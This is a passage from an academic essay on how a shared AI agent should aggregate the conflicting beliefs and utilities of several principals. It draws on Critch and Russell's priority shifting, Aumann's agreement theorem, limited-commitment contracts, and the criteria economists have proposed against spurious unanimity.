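A Bayesian whose list omits the truth also sees its weight shrink toward zero, even if one hypothesis on the list is close. If the nearest hypothesis is off by ε, Easley and colleagues find that the trader can hold more than half the wealth against an accurate Bayesian for a time of order 1/ε² at most. In the coin example, suppose the truth is 70 percent and Alice knows it. Bob's weight relative to hers falls by a factor of ten about every 107 tosses if he insists on 60 percent, and about every 9,800 tosses if he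 insists on 69 percent. Small errors in a prior therefore hardly matter for an agent that makes only a few hundred informative observations.

Weights that have moved a long way are slow to return if the world changes. Suppose the 70 percent coin becomes fair after 100 tosses, when Alice's weight is 3,700 times Bob's. Bob's forecast is now right, but it typically takes another 94 tosses for the weights to become equal again. Easley and colleagues show that a single change like this can cause large losses for a standard Bayesian. They propose adding a small amount, 1/t² at step t, to the probability of every hypothesis after each update and then rescaling. This keeps any hypothesis's probability from shrinking too quickly. It adds only a bounded loss if the world never changes, and it keeps the regret logarithmic if the world changes a fixed number of times.

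Protecting the principals' weights in the same way, so that nobody's influence disappears for good, can lower both Alice's and Bob's expected utility by their own estimates if it changes what the agent does. Each is sure that the coin will not change, and adding to the weights departs from the formula that Pareto optimality requires. If Bob suspects that the coin might change, the theorem already accounts for that through his prior. The agent would then calculate his weight from a forecast that allows for a change, and his weight would recover sooner after one.

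## Private information, continuing control and the option to leave

After 100 tosses of the biased coin, Bob typically has about 1/3,700 of Alice's weight. The priority-shifting theorem assumes that he still keeps to the policy, that he and Alice had nothing left to learn from each other when they chose it, and that their starting weights are given. Real principals may know things they haven't told each other, and they may be able to switch the robot off.

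### What the principals know about each other

Critch assumes that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, so Alice knows Bob's probabilities, Bob knows that she knows them, she knows that he knows this, and so on. The assumption limits the kind of disagreement the theorem covers. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

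To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives an event a probability of 70 percent, and let K be everything that is common knowledge. Alice would arrive at 70 percent after each possible piece of private evidence consistent with K, because otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of the event given K is an average of these figures, so it is also 70 percent. By the same reasoning, Bob's figure equals his prior probability given K. Since he and Alice share one prior, his figure must be 70 percent too.

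In Aumann's illustration, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out how the other's toss landed, and both revise their estimates to 1/2.

Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In one of Aumann's examples, a number from 1 to 4 is chosen, each equally likely, and Alice and Bob assess the probability that it is 1 or 4. Alice learns whether the number is at most 2, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can deduce the other's. But Bob thinks the number might be 3, in which case Alice would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. If he announces 1/3, everyone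 can rule out 4, and Alice's probability would now be zero if the number were 3. When she says that hers is still 1/2, Bob can rule out 3, and he moves to 1/2.

Two principals who share a prior, trust each other and keep exchanging their probabilities will therefore eventually agree, and when principals agree, the weights stay fixed. Lasting disagreement requires different priors, not merely different evidence. Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do keep disagreeing. He added that they might suspect each other of systematic errors in handling evidence. The priority-shifting theorem doesn't depend on whether Harsanyi was right, because Critch and Russell require only a "persistent disagreement"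 that the agent cannot mediate.

A bet can hurt one principal if the disagreement comes from data that only the other has. Suppose Alice and Bob know that their bakery makes nine red cakes for every green one, so they share a prior of 90 percent for red. Bob has looked in the box and seen a green cake, but he tells Alice only that he expects green. She takes this for a difference in priors and agrees to the earlier bet, in which she gets the cake if it is red and he gets it if it is green. She expects 27 and gets nothing. The robot applied the formula correctly, but it treated Bob's observation as a forecast.

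If Alice knows that she and Bob share a prior, his proposing the bet gives her a reason to refuse it. If he hadn't looked at the cake, he would also expect it to be red, so the bet would be worth only 3 to him and he would prefer to split the cake. He would propose the bet only if he had seen that the cake was green.

### Trading information for weight

Bob has no reason to reveal what he saw, because an even split would give him 20 and the bet gives him 30. Critch suggests that principals could trade, with Alice giving up some of her weight in return for information that improves her beliefs. Both can gain if the information makes the agent's work more valuable.

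For example, suppose the robot has ten free afternoons, five for each owner. An afternoon of planting is worth 10 to Alice in the garden bed with good soil and 0 in the other, but she has no idea which is which, so her five afternoons are worth 25 to her on average. Bob's five afternoons of cleaning are worth 50 to him. Bob dug both beds last year and knows which one is good. If Alice gives him one afternoon in exchange for telling her which one, her remaining four are worth 40 to her and his six are worth 60 to him.

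Critch has no general procedure for such trades, but he proposes that each principal could state their probability as a function of the other's, and that a fixed-point theorem could then be used to select a stable pair of probabilities. In the cake example, Alice starts at 90 percent for red and Bob at 10 percent. If each is willing to move halfway from their starting figure to the other's final figure, the stable pair is about 63 and 37 percent. With equal starting weights, this disagreement is too small for a bet, and the robot splits the cake. Critch notes that there may be several stable pairs. For example, if Alice and Bob would each adopt the other's figure, every shared probability is stable, and the procedure doesn't determine which one to use.

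Principals may also lie about their beliefs. Suppose Alice gives red a probability of 45 percent, Bob gives it 80 percent, and their starting weights are equal. If both report honestly, the robot splits a red cake and gives a green one to Alice, so Bob's expected utility is 0.8 × 20 = 16. If Bob claims to be 95 percent sure of red, his weight after a red cake is just large enough that the robot gives him all of it, and his expected utility rises to 0.8 × 30 = 24. Alice's falls from 25.5 to 16.5.

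### Outside options and the starting weights

An honest Bob gets 16 in this example, but he would get 20 if the robot split every cake. He therefore has good reason to reject the policy, even though it is Pareto optimal and gave both principals equal starting weights. A policy that ignored him completely would also be Pareto optimal. Critch therefore adds a requirement from bargaining theory that each principal must expect at least as much from the policy as from their best alternative to a deal.

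This requirement narrows the choice of weights, but choosing weights may not be enough to satisfy it. Suppose the forecasts are again 90 and 10 percent, and that without a deal Alice could get 20 and Bob 28. The policy worth 27 to each gives Bob too little. Splitting red cakes and giving green ones to Bob is worth 29 to him but only 18 to Alice. No other policy without a random draw satisfies both. A random draw between these two policies satisfies both if it picks the one Bob prefers with a probability between 1/2 and 7/9.

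Such a draw maximizes the weighted sum only if Alice has exactly 2/11 of the weight. But at that weight every draw between the two policies gives the same sum, including draws that Alice or Bob would reject. The weights therefore determine only an edge of the polygon of achievable pairs, and the principals still have to agree on a point along it. Critch suggests altering the utility functions slightly so that the boundary is curved and each pair of weights determines a single point.

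Bargaining theory also has ways to choose the point. John Nash's 1950 solution maximizes the product of the two principals' gains over their outside options. Here it gives the policy Bob prefers a probability of about 64 percent, so Alice expects 21.25 and Bob 28.28. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten would make every product ten times as large and leave the choice unchanged, so Nash's solution, unlike equal weights, doesn't depend on the choice of scales.

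Alice can gain by exaggerating. If she claims she could get 21 elsewhere and Bob believes her, her expected utility rises to 21.75. If she claims more than 22.5, no draw appears to satisfy both of them, and they miss a deal that would have helped both. Critch lists the incentive to overstate one's alternatives as an unsolved problem.

### When a principal can leave

The principals' outside options still matter after they agree on a policy. Critch and Russell point out that a contract that settles bets is useful only if the principals remain willing to uphold it afterwards. They leave the case where principals keep some control over the agent to future work. Economists have studied a similar problem, which they call "limited commitment".

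*Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) is about people who want to insure each other against bad luck but cannot bind themselves to do so. An earlier draft, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993), contains a numerical example. In each period, one of two people, chosen with equal probability, receives one unit of a good and the other receives nothing. Utility is the square root of consumption, and each person values the next period half as much as the present one. If they always share equally, staying is worth √0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.41 to the lucky person. Leaving is worth 1 now and an expected 0.5 in each later period, for a discounted total of 1.5. The lucky person therefore leaves, and equal sharing breaks down.

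Partial insurance is still possible. If the lucky person keeps 0.64 and hands over 0.36, staying is worth exactly 1.5. Average utility per period is 0.70, compared with 0.71 for equal sharing and 0.50 for no insurance. With a discount factor above about 0.59, even equal sharing would be sustainable. Kocherlakota proves more generally that if people are patient enough, efficient plans reach full insurance in the long run despite the lack of commitment.

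*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) derives a simple rule for updating the weights. Each state of the world has a range of relative weights at which both parties are willing to stay. An efficient plan keeps the previous period's weights if they lie within that range, and otherwise moves them to the nearer end. A party who would otherwise leave therefore gets just enough extra weight to be indifferent between staying and leaving. Ligon and colleagues show that the same rule covers a model of political compromise in which power fluctuates between two parties, and each party's share depends on its past as well as its present support.

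The weights have to carry this memory because promises about the future affect what people will accept today. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) studies a general class of such problems, in which Bellman's principle of optimality fails in its usual form. An agent that planned afresh each day would ignore yesterday's promises, and the people who relied on those promises would not have stayed. The paper recovers a step-by-step solution by tracking a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much the objective would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. When a party's constraint binds, its multiplier is added to that party's weight.

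The method doesn't always work when the boundary has straight edges, as the robot's polygon does, because the weights then don't determine the plan. *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) extends the method to such cases by adding lotteries.

### What the option to leave costs

A two-period version of the original cake example shows what is lost when the owners can leave. The robot learns the colour on the first day and divides the cake on the second. In between, either owner can leave and get a utility of 10. Under the original deal, Bob gets nothing if the cake is red, so he would leave. To keep him, the robot has to offer him an expected utility of 10, which it can do by splitting the red cake with a probability of one half and otherwise giving it all to Alice.

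After a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. The robot raises Bob's weight to 0.45, which makes splitting the cake exactly as good as giving it all to Alice, and then draws between the two. Alice gets 25 on average and Bob gets 10. With a green cake, Bob gets 25 and Alice gets 10. Before anyone knows the colour, each of them therefore expects

0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5

instead of 27. The freedom to leave has cost each of them 3.5 by their own estimate, although nobody leaves. If leaving is worth x, for any x up to 20, each expects 27 − 0.35x. At x = 20 they expect no more than they would from an even split.

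Alice and Bob would both gain if they could give up this freedom in advance. For example, each could put down a deposit worth 10 that they would lose by leaving. Leaving would then be worth nothing, the original bet would hold, and neither would ever lose the deposit. Similarly, Ligon and colleagues prove that large enough penalties for breaking an agreement make full insurance sustainable.

But an exit can be worth keeping despite the loss it causes. Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* that limits to commitment keep spouses from exploiting each other and offer a way out of a bad marriage. An owner who fears that the robot has misunderstood their wishes has a similar reason to keep the off switch. The 3.5 is the full loss from the exit only if the robot knows both utility functions and carries out the policy exactly,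 as the theorem assumes.

*Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns* (Beker and Espino, 2015) combines the option to leave with differing beliefs. In one version of the model, one trader has correct beliefs and the other is permanently too pessimistic about how long economic expansions last. If both traders were committed to staying, the pessimist's consumption would tend to zero, as the market selection results predict. When traders can leave and return to living on their own income, the pessimist's consumption never falls below some positive level. Similarly, a shared agent that must keep all its principals would have to preserve some influence for a principal who forecasts poorly but has a worthwhile alternative.

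In Beker and Espino's model, traders use their own beliefs to decide whether to stay, so a losing party may stay longer than the facts warrant, as Bob might have done on the frozen lake. Similarly, the Bob who is certain that the coin is fair expects to recover from a deficit of 3,700 to 1 in about 94 tosses. Whether he waits depends on his patience. If he values each toss 5 percent less than the one before, a benefit 94 tosses away is worth less than 1 percent as much to him as an immediate one.

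There is some evidence that people adjust weights in this way. Ligon and colleagues tested their rule on data from three Indian villages. The rule fully explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income, but wealthier households tended to consume less than it predicted.

Chiappori and colleagues studied couples in 15 European countries from 2005 to 2019. If spouses could commit fully when they married, later wage changes would not affect their relative weights. If they could not commit at all, only current conditions would matter. With limited commitment, a past wage rise should still give its recipient more weight, and therefore more leisure. Chiappori and colleagues reject both full commitment and no commitment in all but four countries. They cannot reject limited commitment in any country, except possibly Greece. Nobody can observe a couple's weights directly,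 so the researchers infer them from working hours, and their results depend on the model that connects the two.

### An agent that knows more than its principals

A principal may lack information that the agent has, as well as information that other principals have. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when one principal can rationally delegate every decision to an agent with other beliefs or values. If the agent shares her values, an earlier theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues shows that she can do so exactly when she "totally trusts" the agent. This means that, for any quantity and any number t, if she learned that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, she would expect that too.

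If values can also differ, the condition is stricter. Suppose Alice learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. If she would then strictly prefer one option to another, the agent must have the same strict preference.

The proof constructs a decision that exposes any disagreement. Suppose Alice would prefer option a to option b if she learned the agent's beliefs and values, but an agent with those beliefs and values prefers b. Take two new options. If the agent has exactly those beliefs and values, one option gives a and the other gives b. Otherwise, both have the same result. The agent will choose the one that gives b in the only case where the choice matters, so Alice would do better to choose for herself. The full theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, that it might break a tie either way, and that options can be combined freely. The last assumption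 is strong, because a household robot will rarely face a choice whose result depends on its own beliefs.

Delegation over a narrower range of decisions requires much less agreement. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a principal who gives rain a probability of 50 percent will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent's probability of rain will be either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, and takes 60 percent to mean certain rain and 40 percent to mean certain dry weather. She therefore expects to lose nothing by delegating, whatever the price, and to gain at some prices. Yet if the agent's probability is 60 percent and the price is 0.9, she would want to accept the bet and the agent would refuse it.

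In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she decides herself, she always opens it, and her expected payoff is 2. Bob knows one value that is not in the box. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her expected payoff to 2.33. But he also gets a private bonus of 4 or a private loss of 3 from opening the box, each equally likely, and this bias lowers her expected payoff to 1.92, which is less than she gets by deciding herself. An agent with a bias like Bob's could still be worth using if it had access to better boxes.

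Herrmann and colleagues consider only one principal, but their result also limits when two principals can delegate every decision to the same agent. If Alice and Bob would both do so, the agent must share every strict preference that either of them would have after learning its beliefs and values. Alice and Bob therefore could not have opposite preferences about anything after learning this. If Alice would still want the seedlings planted and Bob would still want the kitchen cleaned, at least one of them should not give the robot unlimited authority. They can still share a robot for household chores if each expects it to do better than their outside option over the decisions likely to arise.

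Alice and Bob can more easily overcome differences in belief, because they may both trust the same forecaster, but their weights can still change. Suppose the robot will announce either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of a dry afternoon, and both owners will adopt its figure. Before the announcement, Alice thinks the chance of dry weather is 80 percent and Bob thinks it is 30 percent. To be consistent with these forecasts, Alice must expect the higher figure with probability 87.5 percent and Bob with probability 25 percent. If the robot announces 90 percent, they agree about the weather from then on, but Alice's weight relative to Bob's rises by a factor of 3.5. If it announces 10 percent, her relative weight falls by a factor of 6. An agent that uses its own forecast for everyone and keeps the weights fixed, as Pitis proposes, does not settle this implicit bet on the announcement, even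 though both principals trust the forecast.

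## Whether agreement based on conflicting beliefs should count

An agent that applies its own forecast to everyone will sometimes refuse a bet that all its principals want. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the agent should satisfy the ex ante Pareto condition, which the impossibility theorems assume and priority shifting is meant to satisfy. If the agent need not act on agreements that come from conflicting beliefs, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with fixed weights may serve its principals properly.

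### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, tell of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back down, and the loser dies. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the men these utilities and beliefs, with no duel worth 0 to each:

| | Utility if the first man wins | Utility if the second man wins | Probability that the first man wins | Expected utility of the duel |
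|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | −5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Second man | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50 | −0.75 |

Two men are considering a duel. The first dreads dying, and the second cares so much about honour that he doesn't mind dying. Each is 85 percent sure that he will win, so both want to fight, and weak Pareto requires the aggregate preference to favour the duel. An agent that averages their utilities and their probabilities values the duel at −0.75 and would call it off.

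Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), a paper from 1997 that a journal published in 2015. Suppose Alice thinks an event more likely than not and prefers the first of two prizes, while Bob thinks the event less likely than not and prefers the second. Both will then prefer a bet that gives the first prize if the event happens and the second otherwise to the reverse bet, but for opposite reasons. Such cases are common in Savage's theory, because two people whose probabilities differ at all will disagree about whether some event is more likely than not.

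### Why such agreement might carry no authority

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich neighbour that has modernized fast. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they see as backward. The others want it because they expect it to add only a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. Everyone supports the bridge, and an international organization would pay for it. Mongin thinks the organization should not treat this support as a reason to build it.

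The argument has three premises. An observer who ranks one option above another on society's behalf needs reasons for the ranking. A preference alone is not a reason, since it may be only a taste. Under the Pareto principle, the observer adds no reasons of their own and uses only people's preferences and the reasons behind them. So when those reasons contradict each other, the observer has no basis for favouring one set over the other, and the agreement doesn't oblige them either to support the bridge or to oppose it.

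Other critics reject ex ante Pareto because the impossibility theorems show that it conflicts with requiring the aggregate to maximize expected utility. Their objection is only as strong as the case for that requirement. Mongin's argument doesn't rely on the requirement.

Mongin accepts that his argument also applies when people share the same beliefs and differ only in their values. In a second version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make life more convenient. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, and the other group does the opposite. Mongin holds that their agreement should not count here either. This is hard to accept, because many ordinary compromises have the same form. If a robot plants in the morning and cleans in the afternoon, Alice may support the plan because she wants the seedlings planted and Bob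 because he wants the kitchen cleaned, with each tolerating the other half. Anyone who thinks that their agreement counts for something has to show why Mongin's argument doesn't extend to such cases.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that the case for respecting agreement is weaker when it rests on different beliefs than when it rests on different tastes. They compare two trades that can be described by the same equations. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple and Bob would give two apples for a banana, so she trades her banana for his apple. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and they bet their dollars on it. Tastes cannot be mistaken, but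 Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil. An outsider may therefore have good reason to talk Ann or Bill out of the bet, but has no reason to talk Alice out of trading for the apple.

An older proposal, which Mongin attributes to an "ex post school" of economists, is to apply the Pareto principle only to sure outcomes and let the planner supply the probabilities. Critics object that outcomes are never final, since even "the first man wins" has uncertain consequences that people may disagree about. The proposal also leaves open where the planner's probabilities should come from.

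### Agreed probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require Pareto indifference only for options whose outcome probabilities all the principals agree on, which excludes the duel. They prove that the aggregate meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, plus a constant, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with belief weights that add up to 1. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights can be negative because the condition covers only indifference.

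The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, since everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options in question. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition never asks the aggregate to respect anyone's beliefs. One can derive it in three steps:

1. Suppose every principal gives an event a probability of ½. Each is then indifferent between "x if it happens, y if not" and "y if it happens, x if not". The aggregate must be indifferent too, whatever x and y are, so it also gives the event a probability of ½.
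2. Suppose Alice gives both of two events, E and F, a probability of 0.8, and Bob gives both 0.3. Take a coin that everyone, including the aggregate, considers fair and unrelated to either event. Savage's finely divisible events supply one. The combination "heads and E, or tails and not F" has a probability of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = ½ for Alice, and also ½ for Bob. By the first step, it has a probability of ½ for the aggregate, which must therefore consider E and F equally likely. The aggregate's probability for an event thus depends only on the principals' probabilities for it.
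3. With a biased coin, "E if heads, F if tails" has a probability that is a weighted average of the probabilities of E and F, both for each principal and for the aggregate. The dependence must therefore be linear.

The effect is easiest to see in a bet and in a trade that shares risk. For the bet, suppose Alice and Bob each have $10, and each person's utility is the square root of the money they have. Alice is sure that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and Bob is sure it is fair. She pays him $6 now, and he will pay her $10 if it lands heads.

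| | Alice's money | Bob's money | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | $10 | $10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| Bet, heads | $14 | $6 | 3.74 | 2.45 | 6.19 |
| Bet, tails | $4 | $16 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

Each principal expects a utility of 3.22 from the bet based on their own beliefs, so both want it. The restricted condition does not count this agreement because they disagree about the odds. An agent that assigns heads their average probability of 60 percent and weights the two principals equally values the bet at 6.11 and refuses it.

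The trade comes from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial investment of $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30 percent. He invests the $1 million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The restricted condition does not count this agreement either, since Agnes and Barry disagree about the chance of success. But an agent that averages their beliefs puts the chance at 60 percent and approves the deal, because at that chance Barry would expect to gain $2.6 million, and Agnes cannot lose money.

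### One belief under which everyone gains

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler would count the agreement between Agnes and Barry directly. Under their no-betting criterion, one option is better than another if every principal affected by the choice prefers it given their own beliefs, and all of them would also prefer it under some single set of probabilities, even if nobody holds those probabilities.

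The start-up deal passes. If Barry and Agnes gave success the same probability, Barry would gain if that probability was above one sixth, and Agnes would gain if it was above zero. The coin bet fails because Alice gains only if the chance of heads is above about 67 percent, and Bob only if it is below about 54 percent. The original cake bet also fails, because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

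Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that the second test has an equivalent form without probabilities. A trade passes exactly when, for every choice of weights on the affected principals, the weighted total of their utilities rises in at least one state. If the total rises in no state for some choice of weights, an agent with those weights would expect no gain from the trade whatever it believed. The coin bet fails with equal weights, because the total falls from 6.32 to 6.19 or 6.00. The couple's deal to let the weather decide whose chores the robot does also fails, because it lowers the equally weighted total by 10 in both dry weather and rain.

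When people are dividing up money, a trade that fails also reveals that their beliefs differ. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler show that a bookmaker who saw the trade could design further bets that the same people would accept even if their wealth had since become completely safe. The bookmaker could make a sure profit by charging a small fee.

The second test uses only utilities, so principals cannot influence it by misreporting their beliefs. Bob could influence how the robot divided a cake in this way, because the robot used his stated forecast. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler imagine regulators asking pension funds to show that their trades make sense under some belief, given a utility function fixed in advance.

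The test is lenient enough that Dietrich's version of the duel passes. If both men gave the first man an 85 percent chance of winning, his expected utility would be 0.10 and the second man's would be 0.15, because dying has a utility of 0 for the second man. In the original story, dying has a utility of −5 for each man, so the first favors the duel only if his chance of winning is above five sixths, and the second only if the first man's chance is below one sixth. The original duel fails the test because no single probability meets both conditions.

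The criterion can also approve a bet because of a state that nobody believes in. In another example from the same paper, Abigail and Bart each have two units of income, which they can put into a joint project. The project pays 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in one state, the reverse in a second state, and 4 to each in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. The criterion approves their project because both would gain if all three states were equally likely. One could prevent this by allowing only beliefs that are mixtures of the principals' own. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prefer not to, arguing that if some of the principals must be wrong, all of them may be. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the criterion may be too narrow for people who are not Bayesians.

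### Every reasonable belief

Under the no-betting criterion, the coin bet is no better than not betting, but it isn't worse either, because both owners want it. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) goes further and allows a planner to condemn the bet. Its example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the stuffing of a pillow. Joe was 90 percent sure it was natural, and Bob was 90 percent sure it was not. The loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would replace it for $50. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

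The belief-neutral criterion treats every mixture of the principals' beliefs as reasonable and ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well under all of them and better under some. One version compares the weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with the weights fixed. With equal weights and utilities that rise in proportion to money, the pillow bet is worse than no bet under every belief. The coin bet is also worse than no bet under every belief, given the utilities in the table. The start-up deal is better than no deal for any positive weights, because every mixture puts the chance of success between 30 and 90 percent, and both parties gain across that range.

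Under a second version, which needs no fixed weights, an option is inefficient if, for each reasonable belief, some alternative would be better for everyone. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the bet gives Alice $11 on average and Bob $9, and both would be better off receiving those sums for certain. If the coin is fair, the averages are $9 for Alice and $11 for Bob, and both would again be better off receiving them for certain. The alternative depends on the belief, but there always is one. Under every belief, no alternative is better for both than $10 each for certain, so the couple's position without the bet is efficient.

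The belief-neutral criterion is so cautious that it often leaves options unranked. In Dietrich's duel, the average of the two men's utilities is positive under the first man's beliefs (0.125) and negative under the second man's (−1.625). With equal weights, the criterion therefore doesn't rank the duel, although the duel passes the no-betting criterion and the averaging agent calls it off. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner to leave the market alone when their criterion identifies no option as efficient or inefficient.

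They also restrict it to cases where the planner knows that some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, but doesn't know which belief is right. They suggest that the planner can infer distorted beliefs by ruling out other explanations. For instance, many people invest heavily in their employer's shares and tend to lose money on them. These investors can't be reducing their risk, since that would mean investing elsewhere, and they can't have better information, since they would then profit, so the remaining explanation is that their beliefs are distorted.

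### Agreement that rests on different evidence

Even an agreed probability can mislead when people have private information. Mongin imagines an urn in which a few of the balls, say 10 percent, are white and the rest are black. Alice and Bob each draw a ball in private and put it back. Each then states the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10 percent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10 percent, an agent that follows the restricted condition adopts the average, which is also 10 percent. But anyone who hears both answers, including Alice and Bob, can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

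*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) gives an example in which the planner shares the mistaken agreement. The truth lies in one of four regions. Two people and the planner each learn that it lies either in region 4 or in one other region, which is different for each of them. All three give region 4 a probability of ¼. They therefore prefer an option that pays off everywhere except in region 4 to one that pays off only there. But any two of them together have enough evidence to know that the truth is in region 4, which makes the second option better. A planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition could also see which regions each of them has ruled out, and could pool the evidence instead.

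Agreement can be spurious even when no one has private evidence. Dietrich describes people who all want Britain to stay in the European Union because they believe that leaving would harm the economy. Some believe this because they think government advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong.

Pivato and Tchouante propose applying Pareto only where differences in evidence and opinion hardly matter. They draw on Henri Poincaré's explanation of why people agree about roulette wheels without understanding the mechanics. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about what fraction of the afternoon will be dry. Alice's probability density rises linearly from zero at 0 to its maximum at 1, and Bob's falls linearly from the same maximum at 0 to zero at 1. Alice gives a 45 percent chance that the first decimal digit of the fraction is even, and Bob gives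 55 percent. For the second digit, the figures are 49.5 and 50.5 percent, for the third they are 49.95 and 50.05, and for later digits both get ever closer to 50.

Pivato and Tchouante consider sequences of options that depend on later and later digits, or on similar events. They require that if all principals prefer one sequence to another in the limit, the aggregate must not have the opposite preference. In the limit, each sequence amounts to the same lottery for everyone, so the separating-hyperplane proof of Harsanyi's theorem applies again. If all the principals strictly rank some pair of lotteries the same way, the condition holds exactly when the aggregate's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities with no negative weights. News that at least half the afternoon will be dry may change both forecasts greatly, but it leaves the later digits almost evenly divided, so private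 evidence cannot create a false agreement about them.

The theorem doesn't restrict the aggregate's beliefs, which Pivato and Tchouante consider an advantage. They think ethics should determine the weights on the principals' utilities and evidence should determine the probabilities, and they see no reason why one theorem should settle both. For anyone who wants to tie the aggregate's beliefs to the principals', they offer a separate condition. It covers only bets with the same two possible outcomes, and everyone must rank those outcomes the same way. For expected-utility maximizers, it again yields a weighted average of beliefs. Mongin's urn example counts against this condition, since Alice and Bob would both bet on an odd number. An agent that adopts only the first condition still needs another source for its forecast.

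### The case for the principals' own beliefs

None of these criteria gives Alice and Bob a reason to hand their affairs to an agent that refuses what they both want. Principals can only use their own beliefs to decide whether to join an arrangement. In the original cake example, each of them expects 20 from a robot that splits every cake and 27 from one that settles their bet. They will buy the second if both are for sale, and if only the first is available, they can still make the bet privately. Whether principals will accept an arrangement matters most when a failed agreement is dangerous, as with Critch's two countries and their shared AI system.

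Refusing the bet is also paternalistic. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong admit this and call their version "collective paternalism". It applies only to disagreements within a group, not to a lone investor who puts everything into one company's shares. They add that each party to the pillow bet believes he is harming the other. Joe expects to gain $35 on average and expects Bob to lose $85. They see this as a reason for even a libertarian to worry, although one of the three objects to calling it an "externality", the usual term for harm to others. A defender of the bet can reply that Bob consented. A planner who forbids the bet also overrules both men, although one of them may be right. In slides from 2012, the three warned that "one cannot liberally overturn revealed beliefs".

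A more radical defence denies that the parties have any beliefs that could conflict. Choices reveal a probability separate from a utility only if we assume that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. Dietrich notes that someone who drops this assumption may reject the idea of spurious unanimity, and cites Yves Sprumont as a defender of this behaviourist view. On this view, the bet on oil is no more objectionable than the trade in fruit. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler accept that the view is coherent, but point out that people treat the two cases differently. We ask experts for probabilities but not for tastes, and we criticize a bet when its odds are unreasonable. Few people who design an agent with its own forecast could adopt the behaviourist view, because they already treat some probabilities as better than others.

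Pitis objects that the betting policy's outcome is "socially suboptimal" when the agent has better information than its principals. In the cake example, suppose the robot knows that 90 percent of cakes are red. By its forecast, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. If it instead ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise split it evenly, Alice's expected value would still be 27 and Bob's would rise to 6. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each owner, while an even split is worth 20 to each. In both cases, the robot knows of a policy that is better for at least one owner than the policy they chose and worse for neither.

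If the owners trust the robot's information, the robot can share it, and they will withdraw the bet themselves. Pitis therefore suggests trying to bring the probabilities together. The conflict remains only if the owners hear the robot's forecast and don't believe it. The robot must then either carry out a policy that it expects to serve them badly or impose a forecast that they reject.

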